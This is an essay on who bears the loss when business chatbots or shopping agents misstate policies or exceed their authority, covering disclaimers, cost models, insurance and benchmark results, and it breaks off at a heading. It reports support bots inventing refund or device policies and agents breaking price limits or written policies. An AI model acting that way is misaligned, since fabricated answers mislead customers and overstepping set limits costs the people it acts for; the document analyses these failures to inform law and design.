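A New York bill introduced in 2025, A222, would bar a company from disclaiming liability when its chatbot's misleading or incorrect information causes a customer financial loss. Telling customers that they are talking to a machine would not be enough to avoid liability. The bill does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse if it does not pass by the end of this year's legislative session.

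### Three notices on the same help chat

Suppose the retailer runs a help chat that answers questions about prices and refunds but can't issue refunds itself. It is considering three notices:

1. Above the text box, in ordinary type: "This assistant cannot agree discounts or refunds. Please ask our staff."
2. Below the text box, in small grey type: "AI can make mistakes. Check important information."
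3. In the terms that customers accept at checkout: "Nothing our assistant tells you forms part of this contract, and we accept no liability for it."

The table shows whether each notice, used alone, would probably defeat a British consumer's contract claim for £400. The answer depends partly on what the chatbot wrote before the sale.

| Notice | "I can give you £400 back" | "Everyone who buys this sofa gets £400 back" |
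|---|---|---|
| Authority notice | Probably yes | Probably not, because the chatbot is reporting an offer |
| Accuracy warning | Probably not | Probably not |
| Liability term | Probably not, because it is likely to be unfair | Probably not, for the same reason |

The authority notice would probably also be effective against the first promise in most other countries, and against business customers. It is weaker against the second promise, but the retailer could improve it by adding "All our current offers are on this page", with a link. A shopper who then found no £400 offer there would have good reason to doubt the chatbot.

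The accuracy warning might be slightly more effective against a negligence claim for £100, particularly if the chatbot's answer was surprising. A court would still want to know how customers were supposed to check the answer, and the notice contains no instructions for doing so.

The results vary most for the liability term. An EU court would probably agree with a British one. In England, the part that keeps the chatbot's promises out of the contract would probably bind the hotel, but the part that excludes liability would have to be reasonable. In the United States, the term might defeat even a consumer's contract claim if the court applied the traditional parol evidence rule.

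## Should the law let companies disclaim these statements?

A standard clause saying that a company isn't bound by its chatbot's promises is more likely to protect an American retailer than a British or German one. Which legal approach is better depends largely on who can prevent the chatbot's mistakes most cheaply, though some writers also object to these clauses as unfair.

### Who can prevent the mistake most cheaply?

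Hinojosa argues that companies are best placed to prevent their chatbots' mistakes. This resembles the economic principle that a loss should fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. Rasmusen (1995), in *The Economics of Agency Law and Contract Formation*, used this principle to work out when a principal should have to honour a contract that its agent made by mistake. He was writing about human agents, but the same test works for software.

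If the law enforces every mistaken promise, customers have no reason to check. If it enforces none, the company has no reason to prevent them. Rasmusen therefore compares the total cost under each rule. Adapted to a company with many customers, his test is that the company should be bound if

E₁ × R + C₁ < E₂ × R + C₂

E₁ is the number of mistakes that still happen when the company bears the loss, and C₁ is what the company spends on preventing them. E₂ is the number of mistakes when customers bear the loss, and C₂ is the cost of their checking. R is what each mistake wastes, whoever pays for it. R is usually less than the amount promised, because a £400 refund mostly moves money from the retailer to the shopper. The waste comes from unwanted purchases, returned sofas and time spent arguing.

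Suppose the furniture retailer faces these (invented) figures:

- Each year 100,000 customers ask the chatbot about prices or refunds.
- The chatbot makes a false promise to 1% of them, and they rely on it.
- Each mistake wastes £100.
- The retailer could prevent 90% of the mistakes by spending £30,000 a year on testing and reviewing chats.
- A customer could look up the real rule in five minutes, which costs £1 of their time and also catches 90% of mistakes.

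If the retailer is liable, it will spend the £30,000, because this prevents £90,000 of losses. The remaining 100 mistakes waste £10,000, so the total cost is £40,000.

If customers bear the loss, checking an answer saves each of them 90p on average but costs £1, so a sensible customer won't check. All 1,000 mistakes then happen and waste £100,000. Even if everyone checked, the total cost would be £110,000, because they would have to look up 99,000 correct answers to find the 1,000 wrong ones. On these figures, the retailer should be liable, mainly because it can fix the chatbot once for everybody.

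The answer changes if checking is easier. If the chat window shows the real refund rule under each answer, a check might take 30 seconds, or 10p of a customer's time. Checking would then cost customers £10,000 in total, and the remaining mistakes would waste another £10,000. The combined £20,000 is half the cost of making the retailer liable. The two rules cost the same when a check takes about 90 seconds, or 30p of a customer's time.

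| Change to the figures | Total cost if the retailer is liable | Total cost if customers bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | £40,000 | £100,000 |
| Checking costs 10p and everyone checks | £40,000 | £20,000 |
| Checking costs 10p but only half of customers check | £40,000 | £60,000 |
| Checking costs £1, but only 2,000 answers look suspicious and they include every mistake | £40,000 | £12,000 |
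| The retailer has only 5,000 customers a year | £5,000 | £5,000 |

The third row matters because people may not check even when checking would benefit them. At 10p a check, the disclaimer is the cheaper rule only if more than three-quarters of customers check. The Hamm court's finding that many consumers trust computer-generated answers suggests that this is a lot to expect.

The fourth row covers mistakes that are easy to spot, such as an 80% discount. Rasmusen points out that the third party has the advantage of being present when the agent makes the mistake.

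In the last row, the shop is too small for £30,000 of prevention to be worthwhile, and its customers still have no reason to spend £1 on a check. There are 50 mistakes under either rule, so the choice of rule affects only who pays for them. The same is true of the large retailer if its chatbot improves enough to mislead only one customer in 1,000.

### Should software bind a company less than its staff do?

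In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that a company should be as responsible for its AI agents as for its employees. A company is bound by contracts that a human agent signs in its name. They write that excusing a company because software did the work would be "a massive handout" and would encourage companies to replace staff with AI even where the AI makes more mistakes.

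Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, reach a similar conclusion. They argue that because liability often depends on what someone intended, and AI systems don't have intentions as humans do, the law should judge the systems by objective standards and hold the people who use them responsible. In general, they write, nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent". MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, applies the same principle to Meta, arguing that it should be liable for chatbot advice that would create liability if a human gave it.

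On the retailer's figures, a disclaimer could distort its choices. Suppose staff could do the chatbot's work for £150,000 a year and would make 100 mistakes, while the chatbot costs £80,000 to run. If the retailer is liable for mistakes by either, staff cost it £160,000 and a well-tested chatbot costs £120,000, so it automates the job and pays for the testing. If it can disclaim only the chatbot's mistakes, it will choose an untested chatbot for £80,000 and leave customers with £100,000 of losses. The total cost is then £180,000, which is £20,000 more than keeping the staff.

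However, this argument supports only equal treatment. A shop can put up a sign limiting what its sales assistants may agree to, so it should be able to do the same for a chatbot. If a merger clause in an American contract cancels a salesperson's earlier promise, equal treatment is no reason to stop it from cancelling a chatbot's. Anyone who objects to both needs a different argument, such as the one about costs.

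A company could also reply that employees and software aren't alike. Riedl and Desai explain that a human agent who spends $50 more than the principal authorised may have to pay the $50 back. This gives the agent a reason to be careful and the principal someone to recover the money from. A chatbot can't repay anything. But the company, not the customer, chose the chatbot knowing this, and it may be able to recover the money from the supplier.

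A company might cite Ayres and Balkin, who conceded in 2024 that relying on a language model's output was unwarranted "under current conditions", so users should verify it. But they were discussing defamation by people who ask a model for damaging claims about someone and then publish the answer. A shopper who asks a retailer about its own refund rules has already gone to the obvious source. Ayres and Balkin also say that a warning doesn't excuse a careless design.

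### Choice, prices and innovation

Supporters of disclaimers can appeal to freedom of contract. Some customers might prefer a cheaper shop that doesn't honour its chatbot's promises, and companies will probably pass on the cost of liability in higher prices. In the starting example, though, liability costs 40p per customer and a disclaimer costs £1, so customers who knew those figures would choose to pay the 40p. They would prefer the disclaimer if the real rule appeared under every answer, because the total cost would then be only 20p each.

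But customers don't know how often the chatbot is wrong, so they can't tell whether a lower price makes up for the disclaimer. The retailer can find out, but it has little reason to tell them. Rasmusen notes that people sometimes avoid proposing a contract term because doing so would reveal something they want to keep private. A retailer that announced "We may not honour what our assistant tells you" would reveal its doubts about the assistant, so it has a reason to put the clause where few customers will read it.

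Liability can also make the service worse, because a cautious retailer might replace its chatbot's answers with links to the refund page or make customers wait for an employee. Customers who would have gotten correct answers from the chatbot would be worse off. But if a disclaimer means that customers have to verify every answer, the chatbot is little more useful to them than the link.

Hinojosa considers the objection that liability will hinder innovation, because companies will adopt AI more slowly or spend too much on compliance. She replies that liability encourages companies to make chatbots more accurate, set clearer limits on them and keep people involved. She also writes that the law should not subsidise an innovation that works only by moving costs to consumers. Schneier and Sanders accept that many uses of AI agents may stop being profitable and say they are "OK with this outcome."

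These replies are convincing as long as companies pay roughly what their mistakes cost. Rasmusen agrees that a principal who doesn't bear the cost of an agent's mistakes will be too willing to use agents, but he warns that liability for harm unconnected with the agent's job would act "like a tax on hiring agents". Making a company pay much more than its mistakes cost can have the same effect. Suppose a chatbot saves the small shop £10,000 a year in wages and its 50 mistakes waste £5,000. The chatbot is worth having, but if the shop must pay £400 for each mistake, it will owe £20,000 a year and will probably switch the chatbot off. The innovation objection is therefore stronger against enforcing every promise in full than against compensating customers for their losses.

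Companies also worry about customers who try to exploit a chatbot, such as the one who reportedly spent an hour getting an 80% discount. The law already provides defences against these customers, so a general disclaimer would add little protection, and it would also defeat the honest sofa buyer's claim. A stronger argument for a disclaimer is that, without one, a company may pay a doubtful £400 claim because a lawyer would cost more. Chat logs make these claims cheaper to investigate, though someone still has to read them.

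### Can the company pass the loss to its supplier?

The small shop also complains that it bought its chatbot from a supplier and can't inspect or retrain the underlying model. But it chose the product and signed a contract with the supplier, and the sofa buyer did neither. The shop could ask for an indemnity, a promise by the supplier to cover what the shop has to pay its customers.

An indemnity could also reduce the number of mistakes. A shop with 5,000 customers wouldn't spend £30,000 to prevent £4,500 of losses. But if 20 such shops use the same chatbot, and one £30,000 testing programme works for all of them, the supplier can prevent £90,000 of losses, which makes it the least-cost avoider.

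*Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act for people on online platforms, also proposes giving responsibility to whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. The provider of an AI agent would answer for actions outside the agent's permitted scope, and the account holder would answer for fraudulent instructions. Providers of high-risk systems might need insurance or a bond to cover claims. Ayres and Balkin would likewise divide duties by role among the companies that train a model, adapt it and offer it to users.

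Suppliers have an interest in resisting this. OpenAI's terms in 2023 placed responsibility for ChatGPT's output solely on the user, according to Live Science's *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*. A large retailer may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small shop usually has to accept the standard ones. Even an agreed indemnity is worth little if the contract caps it at a few months' fees or the supplier goes out of business.

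New York's proposed ban on chatbot disclaimers would not solve this problem, because the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) excludes developers that license their technology to the company using the chatbot. A small shop would have to pay its customers and then rely on its contract with the developer to recover any of the money.

### Can the company insure against it?

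Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they could cover AI's mistakes by default. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that lawyers call this "silent AI" and that it is ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

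These exclusions probably make little difference to the sofa retailer. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that they remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. An unpaid £400 refund is none of these, so a general liability policy would probably not have covered it anyway.

Errors and omissions policies, which cover mistakes in a business's professional work, are more relevant. The law firm Fenwick writes that technology companies' versions of these policies could cover liability for software errors. But in 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for such policies. According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion applies to content and communications that a policyholder generates with AI, which would seem to include almost anything a chatbot tells a customer.

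It is still unclear how many insurers will use exclusions like these. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal, expects them to spread quickly but thinks some insurers will cover the risk for a higher premium. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk information to insurers, said insurers were removing AI cover faster than they were adding it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

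Insurers worry about many claims arriving at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI vision system that passes a run of defective products before anyone notices. According to The Decoder, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle one $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims. If hundreds of shops use the same model and an update makes it promise refunds they don't offer, the shops could all file claims in the same week.

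Companies can use the same point to argue for disclaimers, since correcting every copy of a chatbot at once doesn't reduce what the company already owes. The best reply is that a disclaimer spreads the same total loss among customers. Most of them could bear £100 more easily than a small shop could bear £1 million, but they could have done nothing to prevent the loss.

Some insurers now offer cover specifically for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines a technical standard, independent testing and insurance. Fortune (2025) says that its cover could apply if an AI assistant in finance "fabricates a policy", and that the price reflects how safe the system is. ElevenLabs, which supplies AI voice agents, says it was the first company with a policy based on AIUC's standard, after 5,835 technical tests. Its announcement said businesses could now insure against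 AI agents giving customers incorrect information, but did not mention the price or the maximum payout. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that a start-up called Harbor plans to monitor a company's AI agents, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk.

Such policies could help with a large, sudden loss. They are less useful for a single £400 refund, which would normally be below the excess (the part of each claim that the policyholder pays). An insurer might also refuse to pay for promised discounts, because liability policies often exclude debts that a business takes on by contract.

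If the new insurance becomes widely available at a reasonable price, small companies will have less need for disclaimers. The insurance also depends on companies being liable, because a shop that could disclaim every mistake would have no reason to buy it. The shop would then also lose the incentive to make its chatbot safer in return for a lower premium.

### Possible compromises

**The law could compensate customers only for what they lost by relying on the promise.** The sofa buyer would get £100 instead of £400. Rasmusen favours something similar for mistakes by agents. In his example, an agent agrees to pay $700 for a refrigerator with a market price of $400. Full contract damages would give the seller $300, but the seller may have lost almost nothing by relying on the deal. Rasmusen thinks damages of that size would make principals take too much care. Suppose the retailer has already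 cut its mistakes to 100 a year, and spending a further £15,000 would prevent half of those. This would prevent only £5,000 of waste, but a retailer that owes £400 for each mistake would spend the money because it would save £20,000 in refunds.

That reasoning assumes every misled customer makes a claim. If only one in four does, paying each claimant £400 costs the retailer the same as paying £100 to everyone it misled. Many people won't pursue £100, so limiting damages to the reliance loss could make retailers too careless. This seems the more likely problem for small consumer purchases.

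**The law could bind the company only to promises within the ordinary range.** Rasmusen suggests that a principal should be liable for an agent's small mistakes but not for large ones. If the agent had agreed to pay $450 for the refrigerator, the seller might have thought the buyer was paying extra for quick delivery. At $700, the seller could easily tell that something was wrong. Apparent authority already produces a similar result, but a specific rule could also make disclaimers ineffective for ordinary promises. It would be hard to decide what counts as ordinary. A fixed limit of 20% off would be predictable but would leave the sofa buyer with nothing. A limit based on each shop's usual discounts would be fairer but would cause more disputes.

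**The law should protect a company that confirms the deal in writing.** If the checkout page summarised the price and every discount and refund, the company would not be bound by anything missing from the summary. Checking would then take little effort, as in the second row of the table. The summary would have to cover refunds that customers claim later, or it would not have helped someone in Moffatt's position. It would also have to be short enough for most people to read. A confirmation sent after payment should count only if the customer can still cancel without losing money.

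**The law could give companies time to put things right.** Under the New York Assembly bill, a company would escape liability for a customer's financial loss if it corrected the information and "substantially or completely" cured the harm within 30 days of notice. Customers could get their money without going to court, and companies would have a reason to respond quickly. But the bill refers to curing the harm rather than keeping the promise, so the retailer could probably satisfy it by paying the sofa buyer £100. The retailer might also wait for complaints and pay nothing to customers who don't complain. A separate duty in the bill is meant to prevent this by making companies responsible for keeping their chatbots' answers consistent with their formal policies.

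An earlier version, published by the New York State Senate, covered only organisations with more than 20 employees. That would have protected small shops, but customers often can't tell how many people work for an online business, and they lose the same amount whatever its size. Requiring the supplier to share the cost would help small shops without taking anything from their customers.

**The law should let companies disclaim promises to businesses but not to consumers.** The hotel that bought 40 sofas stood to lose £4,000 if the chatbot's promise was false. If 1% of such promises are false, the hotel risks £40 on average, so it is worth spending £5 on a phone call to check. An individual shopper risks only £1, which is less than the call would cost. The hotel can also negotiate the contract, which makes the argument from freedom of contract more convincing. However, a self-employed accountant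 who buys one sofa for an office is in much the same position as a consumer. Purchase size is therefore a better guide than customer type, although courts could more easily apply a rule based on customer type.

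## Who is bound when the buyer uses an AI agent too?

In the disputes so far, the company used the software and the customer was a person. Customers are now starting to use their own AI agents. An estimated 23% of American consumers reported recently buying something with some help from AI, according to Pinsent Masons' *Retailers need to respond to the rise of agentic AI in commerce*, although about half said they weren't ready to let an AI agent handle a whole purchase without them.

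Suppose a shopper gives a shopping agent a stored card and a delivery address, and tells it to buy a grey sofa for no more than £900. The agent buys the retailer's grey sofa for £1,000, and the shopper wants to cancel.

### What can the seller infer?

Like a company's chatbot, a shopping agent is not a legal agent, so lawyers again have to borrow agency rules or attribute the program's acts to its user. Under section 14 of the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a contract can exist even if no person reviewed the purchase. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a user's commands and settings could be evidence of express authority. Authority might also be implied if the user has repeatedly let the agent make similar purchases.

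A shopper who asks only for "a good grey sofa" therefore has little ground for complaint if the agent pays £1,000 for one worth £900. The purchase was within the instruction, and people can't normally get out of a contract just because it was a poor bargain. But if the shopper had set a £900 limit, the agent would have had no actual authority to spend £1,000, and the retailer would have to rely on apparent authority to hold the shopper to the purchase.

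The shopper is probably bound. The retailer knows that somebody gave this agent a working card, an address and perhaps access to a customer account. It can reasonably infer that the shopper wanted the agent to buy the sort of thing people usually order from a furniture shop. It can't see the £900 limit, just as a customer at the refunds desk can't see the assistant's £50 limit.

An order for forty sofas to a one-bedroom flat would be different, because a working card isn't evidence that anyone wants forty sofas. Nilesh Patel's *Contracting By Agent* (2026) makes the related point that a successful card payment shows that the payment system recognised the transaction, but not that the buyer agreed to all the seller's terms. If a thief set up the agent with a stolen card, the cardholder has done nothing from which the retailer could infer authority.

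The agent's own claims also do little to establish its apparent authority. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, illustrate apparent authority with a bar manager who tells a supplier that she may sign contracts for the bar. Under the rule in *Armagas*, her statement alone wouldn't give her apparent authority, though her job might. The case is weaker for a shopping agent that tells the retailer "my user has approved up to £5,000", because it has no job title from which the retailer could infer authority. Pinsent Masons advise retailers to consider how they verify an agent's authority. If the payment mandate shows the £900 limit, a retailer that ignores it can't reasonably believe that the agent may spend more.

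A shopper who learns the price and keeps the sofa anyway has probably ratified the purchase, and is then bound even if the agent exceeded its authority. In the EU and the UK, though, a consumer can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. That right would let the shopper return the sofa, but it doesn't cover some purchases, such as a hotel room for fixed dates.

### Terms that nobody read

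Patel gives the example of a household shopping agent that buys a suitable replacement product, but on terms that turn the purchase into a subscription. American courts usually enforce standard online terms partly because the customer had a chance to read them, but in this case the customer never saw the page.

Patel thinks this gives customers a stronger argument that the process was unfair, which is one half of the usual test for unconscionability. It doesn't help them with the other half, showing that the terms are too harsh, because the terms are no harsher than before. The seller can reply that the customer chose to leave the checkout to an agent. That reply is more persuasive for an ordinary delivery charge than for a subscription the customer never asked the agent to buy.

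British sellers must also give consumers certain information before a sale. Pinsent Masons think sending it only to the consumer's AI agent is probably not enough, and suggest requiring the agent to confirm that the consumer has understood the terms.

### Correcting an error under section 10

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act deals with people who make a slip while buying from a machine. Suppose someone types 10 instead of 1 when ordering sofas from an American retailer's automated shop. The buyer can cancel the order if all these conditions are met:

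1. The shop's program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
2. On learning of the error, the buyer promptly tells the retailer about it and says that they did not intend to be bound.
3. The buyer takes reasonable steps to return the goods, or destroys them if the retailer asks.
4. The buyer has not used the goods or received any benefit from them.

The retailer can't remove this right in its terms. It can avoid the problem by showing a confirmation screen before the order goes through, as the Act's drafters hoped sellers would.

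The rule probably does not cover a mistake by the buyer's own AI agent. The standard wording, which appears in the West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error*, covers a mistake "made by the individual" while using the other side's electronic agent. In their comment on section 10, the drafters add that this part of the section applies only to errors made by individuals. On that reading, the rule would not cover the mistake if a buyer clearly asked for one sofa and the buyer's agent ordered ten.

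The buyer's best reply relies on the drafters' comment on section 9, which treats the acts of a person's electronic agent as that person's own. If the agent's click counts as the buyer's when the retailer wants to prove a contract, the agent's error should arguably count as the buyer's too. But section 10 distinguishes carefully between individuals and electronic agents, so this argument would probably fail in most states. It has a better chance in Nevada, where the Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 719.270 Effect of change or error* omits the words "by the individual" and refers only to an error made in dealing with the other side's program.

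The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads the rule more broadly. It suggests that people may be able to cancel purchases made by shopping agents if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error, without limiting this to errors they made themselves.

Even on the generous reading, the first condition is a serious obstacle. Most online shops show an order summary before payment, and the agent clicks past it. The buyer would have to argue that a screen shown only to a program was no opportunity. A court might hesitate to accept this, since the retailer did what the drafters wanted and the buyer chose to leave the purchase to an agent.

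It also matters whose agent the user is instructing. If the user mistakenly types 10 into an assistant that the retailer provides, the user has made an error in dealing with another person's electronic agent, and section 10 applies in the ordinary way. If the user makes the same mistake while instructing their own agent, the error is still human, but the program receiving the instruction is not the retailer's.

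When section 10 doesn't help, the buyer has to rely on the general law of mistake. American courts may release a buyer from a serious mistake that the seller had reason to know about. This is more likely to help a buyer whose agent orders forty sofas for a small flat than one whose agent pays £100 too much for a sofa.

### What the provider's terms do

A shopper who has to pay £1,000 may want to recover the extra £100 from the company that supplied the shopping agent. The company's terms will often make this difficult. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that providers use contracts to disclaim responsibility for transactions between their users and outside sellers. A provider can go further and make the user solely responsible for the agent's errors.

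Such a clause can't take away the buyer's rights against the seller under section 10. In a dispute between the user and the provider, an American court could find the clause unconscionable and refuse to enforce it, and a European court could ask whether it was fair to the consumer. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to look closely at disclaimers by companies that designed or controlled the AI agent.

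A further, practical objection is that the provider is usually the least-cost avoider, since a shopper may not discover that the agent ignores spending limits until the bill arrives. This argument is weaker if the instruction was vague, because a provider cannot know that a shopper who asked for "something comfortable" hates velvet. It therefore seems reasonable for providers to answer for breaches of clear instructions and for users to bear the risk of unclear ones.

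Stern and Greenwood suggest another way around these terms. The company operating a shopping agent may be the user's legal agent, even though the software can't be. It would then owe the user fiduciary duties, which include acting in the user's interests and avoiding conflicts. Taking money from sellers to recommend their sofas could conflict with those duties. Stern and Greenwood have seen terms of service that expressly create an agency relationship, but note that other providers may prefer to call themselves independent contractors because an agent's duties are so demanding.

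### The European Law Institute's proposals

The European Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts proposals for European legislation, has worked on these questions since 2022. It calls the programs digital assistants. Its proposals are not law, but Twigg-Flesner (2025), who was one of the project's leaders, recommends them in *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law* as a template for Britain.

The first version, the European Law Institute's *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making* (December 2023), treats everything a consumer's assistant does as the consumer's own act, even if nobody anticipated it. The sofa buyer would owe the retailer £1,000, subject to national rules on mistake, and could claim against the assistant's supplier for providing a faulty product.

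In return, the consumer could set the assistant's limits, switch it off, and approve or stop a purchase before it became binding. The institute preferred a right to object, such as a phone alert with a short time to respond, because asking for approval every time would defeat much of the purpose of automation. This makes attribution easier to defend, since a shopper who sees "Buying sofa for £1,000" and does nothing has less reason to complain. That argument may be weaker if the shopper is asleep when the alert arrives.

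The final rules, which the institute's members adopted in April 2025, are kinder to consumers. The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises two of them:

- Under Article 6, suppliers must let consumers confirm purchases or object to them, or allow them to opt out entirely.
- Article 22 limits attribution when an assistant departs from reasonable expectations, for example because it malfunctions.

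The buyer might still be bound if a sofa costs £100 too much, because that is a fairly small departure. An order for forty sofas would probably fall outside reasonable expectations, and the retailer would then bear the loss instead of the consumer. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised concerns at the webinar about fairness to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. She also questioned whether treating assistants as tools really differs from agency theory. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some of the rules might go too far and discourage innovation.

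The interim report proposed that both traders and consumers should disclose that they are using an assistant. But a consumer often won't know which shops the assistant is contacting, so the institute preferred to make suppliers design assistants that identify themselves. This also avoids deciding what should happen to a consumer who fails to disclose.

Disclosure would help a retailer judge what it can reasonably believe about an order, but would also make AI agents easier to turn away. Under the interim report's proposals, traders therefore could not block assistants or treat their users worse without good reason. American law has no such general rule. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that in March 2026 a federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, which logged in to customers' accounts at their request. The case went to appeal and is continuing.

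### When both sides use AI agents

Suppose a hotel tells its AI agent to buy 40 sofas for no more than £900 each, and a retailer has told its own AI agent never to sell them for less than £950. The two agents agree on £925 a sofa, or £37,000 in total. Both have broken their instructions, each by £1,000.

If neither company likes the deal, they can cancel it, so a dispute arises only if one of them wants to keep it. Suppose the retailer delivers the sofas at a cost of £1,200, but the hotel has found the same model elsewhere for £850 and sends them back.

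Article 7 of UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting attributes each AI agent's actions to the company using it, even if the outcome was unexpected. The hotel therefore agreed to pay £37,000, and the retailer agreed to accept it. Each company bears the cost of its own agent's error and can try to recover it from the agent's supplier.

Apparent authority is harder to establish here. The retailer has to show that it reasonably believed the hotel's agent could pay £925, because of something the hotel said or did. But everyone at the retailer was asleep, and nobody there believed anything about the hotel's agent. If the retailer had backed out instead, the hotel would have had the same difficulty.

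| | Attribution | Apparent authority, if a person must hold the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a contract for £37,000? | Yes | No |
| The hotel | Pays £1,000 more than its limit | Pays nothing |
| The retailer | Receives £1,000 less than its minimum | Takes back the sofas and loses the £1,200 delivery cost |

Under the second rule, the loss falls on whoever acted on the agreement first, which has little to do with whose agent made the worse mistake.

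Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell (2025), in *Human Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Agency*, argues that the absence of humans makes much of contract law hard to apply, including its rules on consent, error and intention. Article 12 of a 2005 United Nations convention on electronic contracts prevents a court from rejecting a contract between two automated systems solely because no person reviewed it. But apparent authority also requires the buyer's side to believe that the company's agent is authorized, and Article 12 doesn't remove that requirement.

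One option is for a court to treat the information in the retailer's AI agent as the retailer's own belief, but the court would then have to decide which of the program's records amount to a belief. The European Law Institute's interim report was cautious about a similar step. It would attribute information that an assistant finds for itself to the consumer only if the consumer can see it too, for example in a log.

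The court could instead ask what the retailer's managers believed when they set up the system. They probably assumed that buyers' AI agents would have authority to make their offers. However, this belief was about buyers in general, and the hotel had done nothing to create it.

Finally, the court could ask what a reasonable sales manager would have believed if they had been watching. This gives a sensible result, because £925 for a £1,000 sofa wouldn't surprise anyone. But this test replaces the belief that the doctrine requires with an imaginary one. The hotel is then bound for much the same reason as under attribution, which is that it chose to send software to make the purchase.

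Attribution is therefore the better rule for ordinary deals between two AI agents, though it doesn't solve the problem entirely. If the agents had agreed on £92.50 a sofa because one of them misplaced a decimal point, the retailer would want to argue that the hotel knew about the mistake. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, the majority could ask what the programmer knew because he had chosen the price, but here nobody at the hotel would have chosen £92.50 or known about it until the next morning.

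## How reliably do AI agents keep within their authority?

In the last example, the hotel's AI agent and the retailer's each broke a price limit. How often agents break such limits in practice affects what companies will owe and how much they should let their agents do. Researchers have tested AI agents on written company policies, put them in charge of small shops and let them trade with each other, but some of the best-known errors have come from ordinary customer support.

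### A policy that nobody wrote

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One emailed customer support, and an AI support bot called "Sam" replied that a subscription covered only one device, as a security measure. The company had no such policy. The reply spread online, and several users announced that they were cancelling.

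Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, wrote on Reddit that the company had "no such policy" and that a bot had given the wrong answer. He apologised and said the company had refunded the user and now labelled AI replies to support emails. The label shows that an AI wrote the reply, but it doesn't help customers work out whether the policy exists.

Air Canada's chatbot invented a rule that was too generous, while Cursor's bot invented a one-device limit that was too strict. No customer would sue to enforce that limit, but a consumer who cancelled because of it would have made a decision based on false information about their rights. The EU's rules on misleading practices cover this sort of harm.

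### Why models invent policies

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next piece of text. It has learned from huge numbers of refund policies and support emails, and most support emails answer the customer's question. If a customer asks about a rule that wasn't in its training data, a typical-sounding rule may be a more likely continuation than "I don't know". This may be why Aesthetify's chatbot called the company's directors specialists. According to the company, none of the chatbot's training material called them that, but many doctors who offer cosmetic treatments are specialists.

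Companies can reduce the problem by giving the model the real policy or having it look the policy up. But the model can still misread the text, and the text may not cover the customer's situation. Sometimes the agent has the rule but lacks a fact needed to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested models on 60 risky cases in which the user's request looked normal but broke company policy because of information the model didn't have. The models broke the policy in 54 to 59 of them. A retailer would have the same problem if its refund agent had no record that a customer had already received a refund. The researchers chose cases in which a model was likely to fail, so these figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary work.

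### Applying a written refund policy

The best-known test of whether AI agents follow a company's policy is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from the customer-service AI company Sierra. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools for looking up and changing orders or bookings. In one task, a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids this, so the agent has to refuse and suggest cancelling and rebooking instead.

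The agent passes if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. Because an agent may pass once and fail the next time, the researchers also measure how consistent it is. Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that the agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

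C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Suppose an agent tries two refund tasks four times each. It gets the first right every time and the second right twice. Its pass^1 is the average of 100% and 50%, which is 75%. Its pass^4 is the average of 100% and zero, which is 50%.

In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, succeeded on a single attempt (pass^1) at 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its rate of succeeding at the same shop task in all eight attempts (pass^8) was below 25%. The software company ZenML, summarising Sierra's work, reports that leading models now routinely score above 80% on the older tasks. On corrected airline tasks, Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists agents with accuracy from 44.6% to 83.1%, so the choice of agent still matters a lot.

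Sierra has also made the test harder. A version released in March 2026 added voice calls and a banking service in which the agent needs much more background knowledge, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. ZenML reports that in May 2026 GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 37.4% on pass^1 and 20.6% on pass^4 in the banking tasks. Sierra called the banking test "far from solved", though newer models have come out since.

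GPT-5.5 succeeded in 37.4% of attempts. If its failures had been random, it would have succeeded four times in a row only about 2% of the time (0.374⁴). The actual figure was ten times higher, so the model must have got some tasks right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. A company's chatbot that misreads a refund rule will therefore probably misread it for most of the customers who ask about it.

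### How often do agents do what the policy forbids?

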